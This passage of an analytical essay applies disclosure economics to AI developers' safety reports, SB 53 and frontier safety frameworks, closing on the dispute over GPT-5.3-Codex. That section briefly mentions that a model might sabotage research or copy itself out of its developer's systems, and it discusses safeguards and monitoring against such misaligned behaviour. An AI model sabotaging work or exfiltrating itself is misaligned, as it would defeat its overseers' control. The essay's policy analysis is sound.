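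People who played both roles still trusted silence too much as receivers, even though they hid low numbers as senders. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers lost about as large a share of their potential earnings as before. Receivers also differed more than the averages show, with most either close to fully sceptical or close to fully naive. A fully naive receiver treats a silent sender's number as equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5.

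Feedback after every round eventually corrected the error. Receivers who got it overrated silence by 0.30 points in the first 15 rounds, 0.29 in the next 15 and 0.03 in the last 15. Their guesses fell throughout, but senders were also hiding fewer of the better numbers, so receivers took about 30 rounds to correct the error. In the fixed-role group without feedback, the error was 0.51 points in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15. Even with feedback, unraveling was incomplete, since the average guess after silence in the last 15 rounds was 1.50.

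Receivers learned much less from statistics than from their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues showed the two groups with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number exactly. Receivers' guesses did not improve significantly over the next five rounds. A public scoreboard of which AI developers disclose which results might similarly do little to help readers interpret silence if they have never found out what a silent developer was hiding.

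### Choosing among AI systems

People who use AI often can't tell how good a system is, even after trying it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions about loan applications, hotel reviews that might be fake and images of possible skin cancers. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies. A new set of systems appeared after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

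Each system had an accuracy score and a rating for the quality of its training data. Good systems did well on both. All bad systems had poor data, but a third of them had a high accuracy score. Participants saw neither measure (no disclosure), only accuracy (partial disclosure) or both (full disclosure). Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only when nine systems were bad, with 30 people in that group and 50 in each of the other six.

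Partial disclosure didn't make people delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems. They got about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Full disclosure added about three correct answers per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. People still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was good. By not delegating the rest, they gave up almost a fifth of what they could have earned.

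When nine systems were bad and participants had no disclosure or only partial disclosure, they still delegated about a third of their decisions. A system picked at random from that set would have been right less than a quarter of the time. Participants without disclosure underestimated the number of bad systems when most were bad and overestimated it when few were. Their beliefs did not improve significantly over time, although they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. This feedback was weaker than in the number game, because good systems sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed.

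In this experiment, Erlei and colleagues decided what participants could see and applied the same rule to all ten systems, so a missing rating revealed nothing about any particular seller. The results therefore can't show whether people would have distrusted a seller that chose to hide its rating. They do suggest that disclosure can help a good seller less than expected. Even when both scores of the one good system were displayed, participants relied on their own judgment instead in about 42% of decisions. If real customers respond this weakly to good news, even a small drawback to disclosure could keep a good developer silent.

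### Shoppers, filmgoers and diners

Before American law required nutrition labels on most foods, salad dressing makers could choose whether to use them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found that all the low-fat dressings had a label but most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling was only partial, since fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

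That fall could have happened even if shoppers had not been naive. Shoppers who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still have learned from the new labels which ones had the most fat, and some would have switched. The study is better evidence that shoppers lacked information they cared about than that they misjudged what a missing label meant.

Films provide a more direct test, because studios sometimes keep a film, usually a weak one, from critics until it opens. If filmgoers saw this as a bad sign, they would stay away. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found instead that among 1,303 widely released films, withholding was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office, and with disappointed audiences. An earlier draft, covering 856 films, found a 15% gain in the United States but none abroad or in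 DVD sales, perhaps because reviews were available by then. Studios choose which films to withhold, so those films may have had other attractions. It's also surprising, if silence is this profitable, that studios withheld only 7% of the films in the draft's sample.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County allow a comparison between compulsory and voluntary disclosure. Inspectors had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, and in January 1998 they began giving each restaurant a card with its grade. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to the restaurant for months. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants,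 and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Where it was voluntary, revenue rose by 3.3% at A restaurants, and B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse.

This suggests that restaurants with poor grades avoided much of the penalty when they could hide the card. Jin and Leslie thought confusion might explain the weaker response, because news coverage had stressed the requirement to post cards without explaining that it did not yet apply in many cities. Diners who don't know whether a restaurant has to post its card will find it hard to interpret a missing one.

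The study is also known for its estimate that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this finding doesn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and the same apparent improvement appeared in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. This criticism concerns the health benefits, so the revenue figures are still useful evidence about how diners read the cards.

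### Whether mandates make readers complacent

If people learn to distrust silence mainly by losing money, a law that protects them from losses may keep them naive. *Disclosure Paternalism* (Bertomeu, 2022) develops this argument in a mathematical model. Investors in the model value silent firms at what such firms turned out to be worth, on average, in the previous period, without considering why a firm is silent. Without a mandate, they overpay at first, then become more sceptical until they value silent firms correctly.

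The earlier example of safety scores shows how a mandate changes this. When 20% of developers had no test result, the correct estimate of a silent developer's score was about 31. Readers who start by assuming a score of 50 would learn after one period that silent developers averaged 33, and after the next that they averaged 31.

Now suppose a law forces 90% of the developers that have a result to publish it. Most silent developers then have nothing to report. The silent group averages about 46, and readers learn to value silence at that level, which is accurate while the law works. If developers then find a way around the law, for example by running a new kind of test that it doesn't cover, every developer with a score below 46 can stay silent. The silent group's average drops to about 32, so readers overrate it by 13 points. Readers who had never had the law would value silence at 31.

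Bertomeu finds that laws requiring disclosure only of bad news make readers even more trusting, because they remove the cases from which readers would have learned caution. In a two-period version of the model, a regulator who cares enough about the future may prefer a weaker mandate at first, so that investors learn this caution.

The number game roughly tests how investors learn in Bertomeu's model. Receivers with feedback guessed 1.90 on average after silence in rounds 16 to 30, which matches the average number that senders had hidden in rounds 1 to 15. In the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50, somewhat below the 1.62 that Bertomeu's rule would predict. People with exact and immediate feedback therefore learned at least as fast as he assumes. People without it were still making large mistakes after 45 rounds. A mandate can't make readers less sceptical of silence if they would never have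 become sceptical in the first place.

His argument is therefore strongest where readers would eventually discover what silent companies had hidden. Investors often do, because a firm that withholds an earnings forecast must still report its earnings later. But a hidden score on a hacking test may never become public, and the catastrophes SB 53 covers should be too rare for readers to learn much from them. For these risks, the learning that readers would lose under a mandate seems a weak reason to oppose it.

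Readers may also misread silence for a reason that doesn't depend on learning. If they know that the law requires a transparency report, they may assume that the report would include any alarming result, although SB 53 requires only "summaries". Jin and colleagues' game had no disclosure mandate, so their results can't show how common this mistake would be.

### Which readers of AI reports are sceptical

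Rival developers are probably among the most sceptical readers, because they run similar tests on their own models and can often guess which results another company has. Regulators can ask for what is missing instead of inferring it. Outside evaluators come closest to having the feedback that worked in the laboratory, because they can sometimes test a released model and compare the result with what its developer left out. Having worked at an AI company may help readers less than expected, since playing both roles in the number game did not make receivers more sceptical.

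Business customers are likely to be sceptical about some omissions and naive about others. A customer soon finds out if a model writes poor code, and can learn to distrust a developer that leaves out coding scores. But it won't learn from ordinary use whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction between the crunchiness of a cereal, which buyers discover at once, and the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Investors are in a similar position, because they see revenue every quarter but may learn about a hidden safety problem only after an accident or a lawsuit.

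Members of the public probably resemble the naive receivers most closely. But the receivers at least saw a blank space on the screen and knew that the sender had chosen to leave it blank, while someone reading a hundred-page system card may not notice that a test is missing. Journalists who know which tests to expect can help by pointing out such gaps.

A missing system card is easier to notice than a missing detail, but none of these experiments or market studies measured whether customers, investors or journalists penalise a developer for leaving out the whole card. Jin and colleagues asked 26 players to guess again for an earlier round, this time without affecting another person's pay, and the average guess rose by 0.2 points. Some players may have guessed low the first time to punish the sender for staying silent, though the change was not statistically significant. For AI, one could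 compare sales, share prices or press coverage after releases with and without a system card. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would be one release without a card, but a single release can't separate the effect of the missing card from everything else about the product.

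## How a legal minimum changes voluntary disclosure

When a law forces some companies to disclose, readers also learn something about the companies that stay silent. If the law removes the worst cases from the silent group, silence looks better and fewer companies volunteer anything. Economists call this *crowding out*. A required report can also leave readers with a question that only further disclosure will answer, and companies then volunteer more (*crowding in*).

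### A duty to disclose scores below 30

In the earlier example, developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer loses 20 points by publishing. Without a law, readers treat a silent developer as if it scored 20, and developers publish scores above 40. Suppose a law requires every developer scoring below 30 to publish its score, and all of them obey.

At first, readers may still assume that a silent developer scores 20. Developers scoring below 30 must publish and those above 40 choose to, so 90% of scores are public. But the silent developers now score between 30 and 40, with an average of 35. Once readers notice this, publishing is worthwhile only for developers above 55. The silent group then runs from 30 to 55 and averages 42.5, which raises the cutoff to 62.5, and so on.

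The process ends when readers value silence correctly. Silent scores run from 30 to P + 20, where P is again the value of silence, so

P = (30 + P + 20) / 2

This gives P = 50, and voluntary disclosure begins at 70 instead of 40. The table shows four developers before and after the law. The figures for those that publish include the 20-point deduction for publishing.

| Score | Without the duty | With the duty |
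|---|---|---|
| 10 | Silent, valued at 20 | Must publish, left with −10 |
| 35 | Silent, valued at 20 | Silent, valued at 50 |
| 55 | Publishes, left with 35 | Silent, valued at 50 |
| 80 | Publishes, left with 60 | Publishes, left with 60 |

Sixty percent of developers disclose with or without the duty. Without it, they are the top 60%. With it, they are the bottom 30% and the top 30%, so readers learn the scores below 30 but no longer see those from 40 to 70. This would suit a regulator looking for dangerous models but not a researcher tracking the typical model.

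For any duty to disclose scores below θ, and any disclosure cost c, the same steps give P = θ + c, and voluntary disclosure begins at θ + 2c. The duty covers the lowest-scoring θ% of developers, but voluntary disclosure falls by θ percentage points, so the total stays at 100 − 2c percent. Once θ reaches 60 here, no voluntary disclosure remains, and raising θ further increases the total.

Crowding out also depends on customers noticing that the law has removed the worst scores from the silent group. If they never notice, they will keep valuing silence at 20, and 90% of scores will stay public.

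### Why the cheapest mandate may cover only bad news

The exact offset depends on the even distribution of scores. With other distributions, a mandate can reduce total disclosure. In *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021) treat this reduction as a benefit. Developers as a group lose by publishing, because they bear the cost while readers' average opinion of them stays the same. The worst scores pull the silent group's average down the most. Requiring developers to publish a few of them raises that average, so many better developers can stay silent and avoid the cost. The efficient mandate therefore covers only scores below some threshold. Developers volunteer scores above a higher threshold and withhold those in between.

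Xue (2019), in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement*, derives the condition that fixes the two thresholds. Let θ be the lower and τ the upper threshold, F(x) the share of companies scoring below x, and f(x) the density of scores at x. The cheapest mandate satisfies

F(τ) − F(θ) = f(τ) × (τ − θ)

In words, the average density of scores in the silent range equals the density at its upper end. When scores are evenly spread, this holds for any duty that leaves some voluntary disclosure. No duty then saves anything, so Xue puts the efficient mandate at zero.

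A bell curve gives a different result. Suppose that scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20 and that publishing still costs 20 points. Solving Xue's equations gives these shares of all developers:

| Scores that developers must disclose | Required disclosure | Voluntary disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Below 18 (the cheapest mandate) | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Below 30 | 16% | 16% | 32% |
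| Below 50 | 50% | 5% | 55% |

The narrow duty removes about three voluntary disclosures for every two it compels. The broad duty crowds out most voluntary disclosure but adds far more than it removes.

In the basic version of the theory, information benefits nobody, so the "efficient" law is the one that leads to the least disclosure. Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue also consider information that helps investors decide what to fund or close down, and Xue finds that the best mandate still covers only bad news. Neither version counts harm to outsiders, which is the main concern with dangerous AI models. Xue also notes that if another party gains everything a firm loses by disclosing, the best law requires full disclosure. Damages that a developer pays to accident victims are a transfer of this kind, but help to attackers is a real loss. The case for letting developers keep middling results private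 is therefore weaker when they fear lawsuits than when they fear misuse.

### What enforcement changes

These calculations assume that everyone obeys the law. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, drop this assumption. In their theory, disclosure is free, but some companies have nothing to disclose and readers can't tell which. A company whose result is below a threshold must publish it. The further below the threshold the result is, the more likely the authorities are to catch a company that hides it. An offender that they catch must publish the result and pay a penalty proportional to what it gained by hiding. If the penalty is ρ times that gain, a company complies when

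chance of being caught > 1 / (1 + ρ)

When the penalty equals the gain (ρ = 1), a company complies if its chance of being caught is more than one half. Companies just below the threshold run little risk, so they are the ones that break the law.

Suppose, as before, that 20% of developers have no result, and that the others must publish scores below 20. The penalty for hiding a score equals the gain from hiding it. The chance of being caught is zero at a score of 20 and rises as the score falls, reaching 50% at a score of 0 under weak enforcement and 100% under strict enforcement. Because publishing is free, developers voluntarily disclose scores from the value of silence upward.

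| Enforcement | Scores whose developers comply | Value of silence | Share of results that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | None | 31 | 31% |
| Weak | None | 33 | 28% |
| Strict | Below 10 | 37 | 25% |
| Perfect | Below 20 | 41 | 21% |

Stricter enforcement leaves fewer bad scores in the silent group, so silence becomes more attractive to developers with scores in the thirties. In this example, stricter enforcement still adds more disclosure of low scores than it removes of higher ones. In Franke and Simons' own numerical example, stricter enforcement also raises compliance, but fewer results become public in total, counting those that the authorities uncover. Readers' average error about a company's value still falls, mainly because fewer of the very bad results stay hidden.

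A broad mandate can restore unraveling when developers stay silent because readers can't tell who has a result, whereas it ended voluntary disclosure when publishing had a cost of 20 points. Suppose developers must publish every score below 50 and all comply. The silent group then consists of developers with no result, whom readers value at 50, and perhaps some with better scores. Every developer with a score above 50 therefore gains by publishing it. Franke and Simons find a similar tipping point when enforcement is imperfect.

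They also find that better detection increases compliance more than higher penalties do. When the penalty equals the gain from hiding a result, raising the chance of being caught by 10% has the same effect as raising the penalty by 20%. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million could be tiny compared with what a large developer gains by hiding an alarming result. In that case, the formula implies that the company will break the law unless detection is almost certain, because getting caught leaves it about where honest disclosure would have. In practice, the scandal would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

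### A required fact and a voluntary one

In the examples so far, the law and the developer's own choice concern the same number. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, considers a company that has two related pieces of information and must report one but may choose whether to report the other. She shows that the required disclosure strongly affects what the company volunteers. According to Xue's summary, the required item can change whether readers take the voluntary one as good or bad news.

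Suppose a company sells an old product and a new one, and investors care mostly about the new one. With no other information, high sales of the old product suggest a healthy company. Once the law requires the company to publish its total sales, high sales of the old product become bad news, because they leave less of the total for the new one. A company with strong new sales now has a reason to publish the breakdown, and investors will suspect that a company that doesn't publish it has weak new sales.

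Mandatory disclosure in safety reports could prompt voluntary disclosure in the same way. If a developer had to publish how many dangerous flaws its testers found before release, and the figure was 40, readers would ask how many it had fixed. A developer that had fixed 38 would want to say so even though the law didn't require it, and readers would suspect that a developer that stayed silent had fixed far fewer.

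### Companies that the law does not cover

A mandate can also lead companies outside its scope to disclose less. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) studied this among private firms in Germany. Since the 1980s, German law had required limited-liability firms to publish their accounts, but only 5% to 10% did. A 2007 reform introduced central enforcement, escalating fines and an open online register, and compliance rose above 90%. Firms with unlimited liability had no such duty before or after the reform.

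The first test used records from 2000 to 2011 at Creditreform, the country's leading credit bureau. After the reform, the availability of accounts in its database rose by 68% for limited-liability firms and fell by 43% for unlimited-liability firms. Before the reform, availability had followed similar trends in the two groups. The fall began only after limited-liability firms' accounts had become public under the new enforcement, which makes the reform a more likely cause than a general trend.

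However, the database shows what the bureau collected, and the bureau had less reason to look for an unlimited-liability firm's figures because it could estimate them from the public accounts of similar firms. Breuer and colleagues therefore ran a second test on what firms actually published between 2008 and 2011. German law requires much more from "medium" firms than from "small" ones, and the dividing line depends on assets, sales and staff. The researchers counted the characters in each firm's filing and divided by the number of clicks it received, a proxy for how many people were interested in the firm. They used much larger firms as a benchmark, which probably publish more than the law requires anyway.

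Medium firms near the line published about 65% more per click than the benchmark predicted, and small firms near the line published about 35% less. On these figures, a 10% increase in disclosure by regulated firms goes with a fall of about 5% among unregulated ones. The gap was wider in industries where firms' fortunes rise and fall together and where more medium firms were nearby, which is consistent with small firms relying on what readers learned from others. A regulated firm can't respond by cutting back its own report, so its neighbors can keep relying on that report.

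The two methods have different weaknesses but produce results in the same direction, which makes this some of the better evidence for crowding out. However, the second method depends heavily on the benchmark, and longer filings aren't always more informative. Breuer and colleagues also acknowledge a rival theory in which firms compete for attention. If regulated firms become more visible, the others may have to publish more to keep investors interested.

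### Disclosing just enough to avoid a law

Some disclosure that looks voluntary may be an attempt to prevent a mandate. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) analyse two firms competing for an investor's money. Each decides in advance how accurate its reports will be. A regulator then decides whether to impose full disclosure, which would help the investor but cost something to introduce and enforce.

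For example, suppose full disclosure is worth 10 to the investor and the firms' current reports are worth 4. If regulation costs 2, it would bring a net gain of 4, so the threat to regulate is credible. The firms can prevent regulation by making their reports worth 8, because the remaining gain of 2 no longer exceeds the cost. If regulation costs 5, reports worth 5 are enough. If it costs 7, the threat is not credible and the firms don't need to disclose more. Firms therefore disclose more voluntarily when regulation costs less, even if the regulator never acts.

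Suijs and Wielhouwer find that firms mostly disclose just enough to avoid regulation. When investments are fairly safe, however, one firm may disclose everything while the other discloses little. The investor can then be better off than under regulation, because nobody pays for enforcement. When regulation is cheap, only this uneven disclosure can prevent it. Each firm would prefer to be the one that discloses less, which helps explain why self-regulation fails.

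Hedge funds disclosed too little to prevent regulation, even after a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, warned them in 2007 that it was coming and that they could still write the rules themselves. Both the United States and the European Union then regulated them. In the early 1990s, companies improved their reports on environmental liabilities after the SEC threatened to act, but the improvement was too small and new rules followed in 1996.

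The AI companies' promises of 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern, since governments were considering binding rules at the time, but they also fit other explanations, such as a wish to reassure customers. These explanations differ in what should happen after a law passes. If developers were publishing to prevent SB 53, they lost that reason when Newsom signed it, though they may still want to avoid stricter rules. New York's new office can add reporting requirements without a new statute, so stricter rules are relatively easy to add there, and the threat of them should be more credible than in California. A federal law that overrode the states and set a low minimum would remove much of this pressure.

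### When more public information draws out more

In the standard theory, better public information reduces voluntary disclosure because readers are less uncertain and so draw milder conclusions from silence. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, show that it can instead increase voluntary disclosure when investors have private information. A silent company's share price then partly reflects that information. When public information improves, investors put less weight on what they know privately, so a company with good news can rely less on the market to discover it and has more reason to disclose it.

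Suppose an AI developer has a score of 80 and would lose 20 points by publishing it. Customers run their own tests, so they value the developer at 65 even when it says nothing. Publishing would gain it only 15 points, so it stays silent. Now suppose a law requires every developer to publish a rough safety rating. Customers rely on the rating and give less weight to their own tests, and their estimate of this developer falls to 55. Publishing the exact score would now gain it 25 points, which exceeds the 20-point loss, so it publishes.

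How a legal minimum affects voluntary disclosure depends on why companies are silent. If disclosure is costly and investors know that a company has the information, a minimum crowds in voluntary disclosure only if the cost is high and investors' own information is more precise than the public information. It crowds out voluntary disclosure if investors' own information is less precise, or if the cost is low enough that more than half of companies already disclose.

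If investors are unsure whether the company has any information, the pattern is reversed, and a legal minimum crowds in voluntary disclosure only if investors are poorly informed. Betting against a silent company is risky because it may have nothing to report and turn out to be excellent. Its shares can therefore be overpriced. Better public information reduces the overpricing, so the company gains less by staying silent. This mechanism probably doesn't apply well to customers and regulators because it works through share trading.

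Banerjee and colleagues also calculate that when disclosure costs companies little and the required report is imprecise, making the report slightly more precise can leave investors knowing less overall, because companies voluntarily disclose so much less. But when companies may have nothing to report, a more precise required report reliably leaves investors knowing more.

Studies of real mandates are divided, as the theory predicts. *The Interaction of Voluntary and Mandatory Disclosures* (Yu, 2011) examines the SEC's 2007 decision to stop making foreign firms that used international accounting standards reconcile their accounts with American standards. The firms then disclosed more voluntarily, which suggests that they were replacing what the law no longer required. Similarly, *Disclosure Substitution* reports that managers who black out parts of a required filing are more likely to volunteer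 a broader figure, such as an earnings forecast.

Other companies disclose more than they must. American firms have to forecast their annual tax rate for accounting purposes, and some also volunteer a forecast in calls with investors. In *A Tale of Two Forecasts*, Chen, Chi and Shevlin found that firms with more complicated taxes are more likely to do this, and that the voluntary forecast contains information missing from the required one. These firms seem to volunteer a forecast because the required figure needs explaining.

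*Carrot or Stick?* examines the SEC's decision to require companies to list their main risks, which had been voluntary. Before the mandate, firms more likely to be sued described more risks, in more readable language. Afterwards, the gap narrowed because the other firms' reports improved, not because the better ones got worse.

A simple correlation between mandatory and voluntary disclosure would not show whether mandates reduce voluntary disclosure. Xue's theory implies that when information is precise or cheap to disclose, the efficient mandate is wider and companies also volunteer more. Heavily regulated industries could therefore have the most voluntary disclosure even if every mandate reduced it. Tests like the German ones are more informative because they estimate what similar firms would have published without the rule.

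### What to expect from AI developers

SB 53 seems most likely to discourage developers from publishing exact scores that are neither alarming nor impressive. Before the law, a missing hacking score could have meant that the model completed 90% of the tasks. If the required summary says that the model stayed below a 50% threshold, the worst remaining possibility is just under 50%. A developer whose model completed 25% now has less to gain by publishing the number, though one whose model completed 2% may still want to publish it to distinguish itself from developers with higher scores.

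The effect could differ from test to test. Developers clearly have results for the tests named in their own frameworks, so if they withhold them, a disclosure cost is the more likely reason. If most leading developers would publish these results anyway, the theory predicts that a legal minimum would crowd out voluntary disclosure. For a new kind of risk, readers may not know whether anyone ran a test. A duty to report on that risk could give developers with good results more reason to publish the details.

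Banerjee and colleagues' examples suggest the same division. An earlier draft, *Disclosing to informed traders* (2021), says mandates should increase voluntary disclosure of research and development results, because these arrive irregularly and can help competitors. Its opposite case is environmental and social reporting, which 78% of S&P 500 companies already did by choice. A system card's results on dangerous capabilities look more like the research case, while its general sections are closer to environmental and social reporting, since most leading developers were publishing them before any law required it.

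Developers that benefit from being candid have little reason to stop when silence becomes more valuable. The longest system cards should therefore shrink least. They could even grow if developers have to do more to stand out once every rival publishes a basic report. Developers that had published little would have to improve their disclosures, as the low-risk firms did under the SEC's rule.

Smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 excuses from summarising their risk assessments, are in the same position as the small German firms. They can disclose less if customers judge them by what the large developers report. It seems plausible that customers would do this when a company builds on another developer's published model, because much of the evidence about the original model still applies. It is less plausible when a company trains its own model with unusual methods, because Anthropic's test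 results provide little evidence about that model.

Counting pages or published system cards can't separate these effects, because the required material increases both counts. A better measure would be the number of exact scores each developer publishes beyond the required summaries, before and after January 2026, grouped by how close each score is to its threshold. If the law is crowding out voluntary disclosure, developers should publish fewer middling scores, while those with the best results continue to publish theirs.

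## Safety frameworks that bind the company that writes them

A system card mostly reports on tests that a developer has already run, while a frontier AI framework consists largely of promises about what the developer will do. Under SB 53, the developer chooses these promises and then has to keep them. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer can lower that risk by following its framework more carefully or by promising less.

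### What a precise promise costs

Take again the developer whose framework requires extra safeguards when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose it has also promised that two outside firms will test those safeguards before release. Its next model completes 52%. One firm finishes on time and finds no problems, but the other is a week late. If the developer releases the model on schedule, it breaks its framework even if the safeguards work. A rival that promised only "appropriate" safeguards for models with "significant" hacking ability could do the same without breaking its framework.

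The more precise promises a framework contains, the more likely the company is to break at least one. If each promise has an independent 2% chance of being broken in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 18% with ten promises and about 55% with 40 (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Even with 40 promises, the expected fines are at most $800,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenues above $500 million. An investigation, bad press or a lawsuit that cites the broken promise could cost much more.

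Enforcement also makes a precise promise more valuable. Before 2026, customers had little reason to trust a promise to delay a risky release, because a developer that broke it faced no specific penalty. A careful developer can now make a precise promise that would be expensive for a careless one to copy, because the careless one is more likely to break it and be penalized. Vagueness therefore warrants some of the suspicion that silence does.

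How strongly a promise binds a developer depends on whether anyone would notice a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. A developer that skips a promised internal review may never get caught, but anyone can see that it failed to publish a promised table. A developer therefore takes the greatest risk when it promises precisely what it will publish.

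A developer that expects to break its framework can revise it first, provided that it publishes any material change and the reason within 30 days. The developer in the example could have cut "two outside firms" to one before the release. If the conflict is spotted in time, a precise promise should therefore seldom do the developer much more harm than the embarrassment of withdrawing it in public. Good faith may not excuse a developer that misses the conflict, because in the text of the law that GovBuddy reproduces, the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of the framework.

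### A legal document beside a voluntary one

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework to comply with the law and kept their older one. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. Anthropic said it would use this framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could exceed or differ from the legal requirements.

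Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy make different kinds of commitment. Anthropic says the framework "describes how we assess and mitigate" the listed threats, which is close to what SB 53 requires. It called the May 2025 version of the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer can keep the first kind of commitment by following a procedure, but the second requires it to hold back a dangerous model until adequate safeguards are in place.

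Anthropic has since changed its voluntary policy too. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, opens by describing the policy as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Stelling and colleagues note that it no longer contains the promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. If the policy isn't Anthropic's legal framework, departing from it doesn't in itself violate SB 53. Falsely claiming to follow it still could, because the law also prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

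In May 2026, OpenAI published its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework still covers OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The table compares two clauses that appear in some form in both documents.

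| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Serious hacking ability | "High": a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "Tier 2": a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing those bottlenecks |
| What OpenAI publishes at a major launch | Scope of testing, "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category", the reasons for deploying the model, and whatever else was decisive | "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" |

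The hacking definitions are almost identical. Both give the same two examples, automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automatically finding and exploiting valuable security flaws. The reference to small organizations is new and might narrow the definition slightly, since a model could help a state's hackers without helping a small group, but it doesn't make the threshold vaguer.

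The publication clause became vaguer. A reader can check a system card against each item on the older list, but almost any system card would satisfy the newer wording, "details". The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less definite in the legal document. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model, without listing safeguards for each tier. It says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

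OpenAI's firmest promises in the Frontier Governance Framework tend to be things the law already requires. The company says it will publish material changes and review the document on the timetable that SB 53 sets. The statute leaves developers to describe their own use of outside assessors, and on this point OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" expert input.

A company can have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. The Preparedness Framework uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on a training-compute threshold, so adapting it to Californian and European law would have been awkward. But moving the more demanding promises outside the legal framework also reduces the penalties the company could face for breaking them, whatever its reasons.

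### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had not yet made this separation when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial.

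The disputed clause concerns models with High hacking ability that a company uses internally. Such a model might be able to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, so the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behavior. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking, and The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

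OpenAI had published its defense with the model, in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy on substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

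The substitute tests are the weak part of this reply. OpenAI acknowledged in the same system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not meet the standard for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI also treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that out, yet accepted a lack of evidence as enough for autonomy, where its tests were worse.

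The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, thought the rule's original wording was unambiguous.

If OpenAI's reading is right, there was no breach. Otherwise, the system card note looks more like a change to the framework than a clarification, and OpenAI would have needed to publish the change with a justification. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. According to Nolan, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

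The clause later had some effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, states that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for internal use because Astra could hack and act autonomously. OpenAI says it paused internal work that did not yet comply. It was applying the rule as reinterpreted in February, and both conditions were met.

### The missing risk tiers

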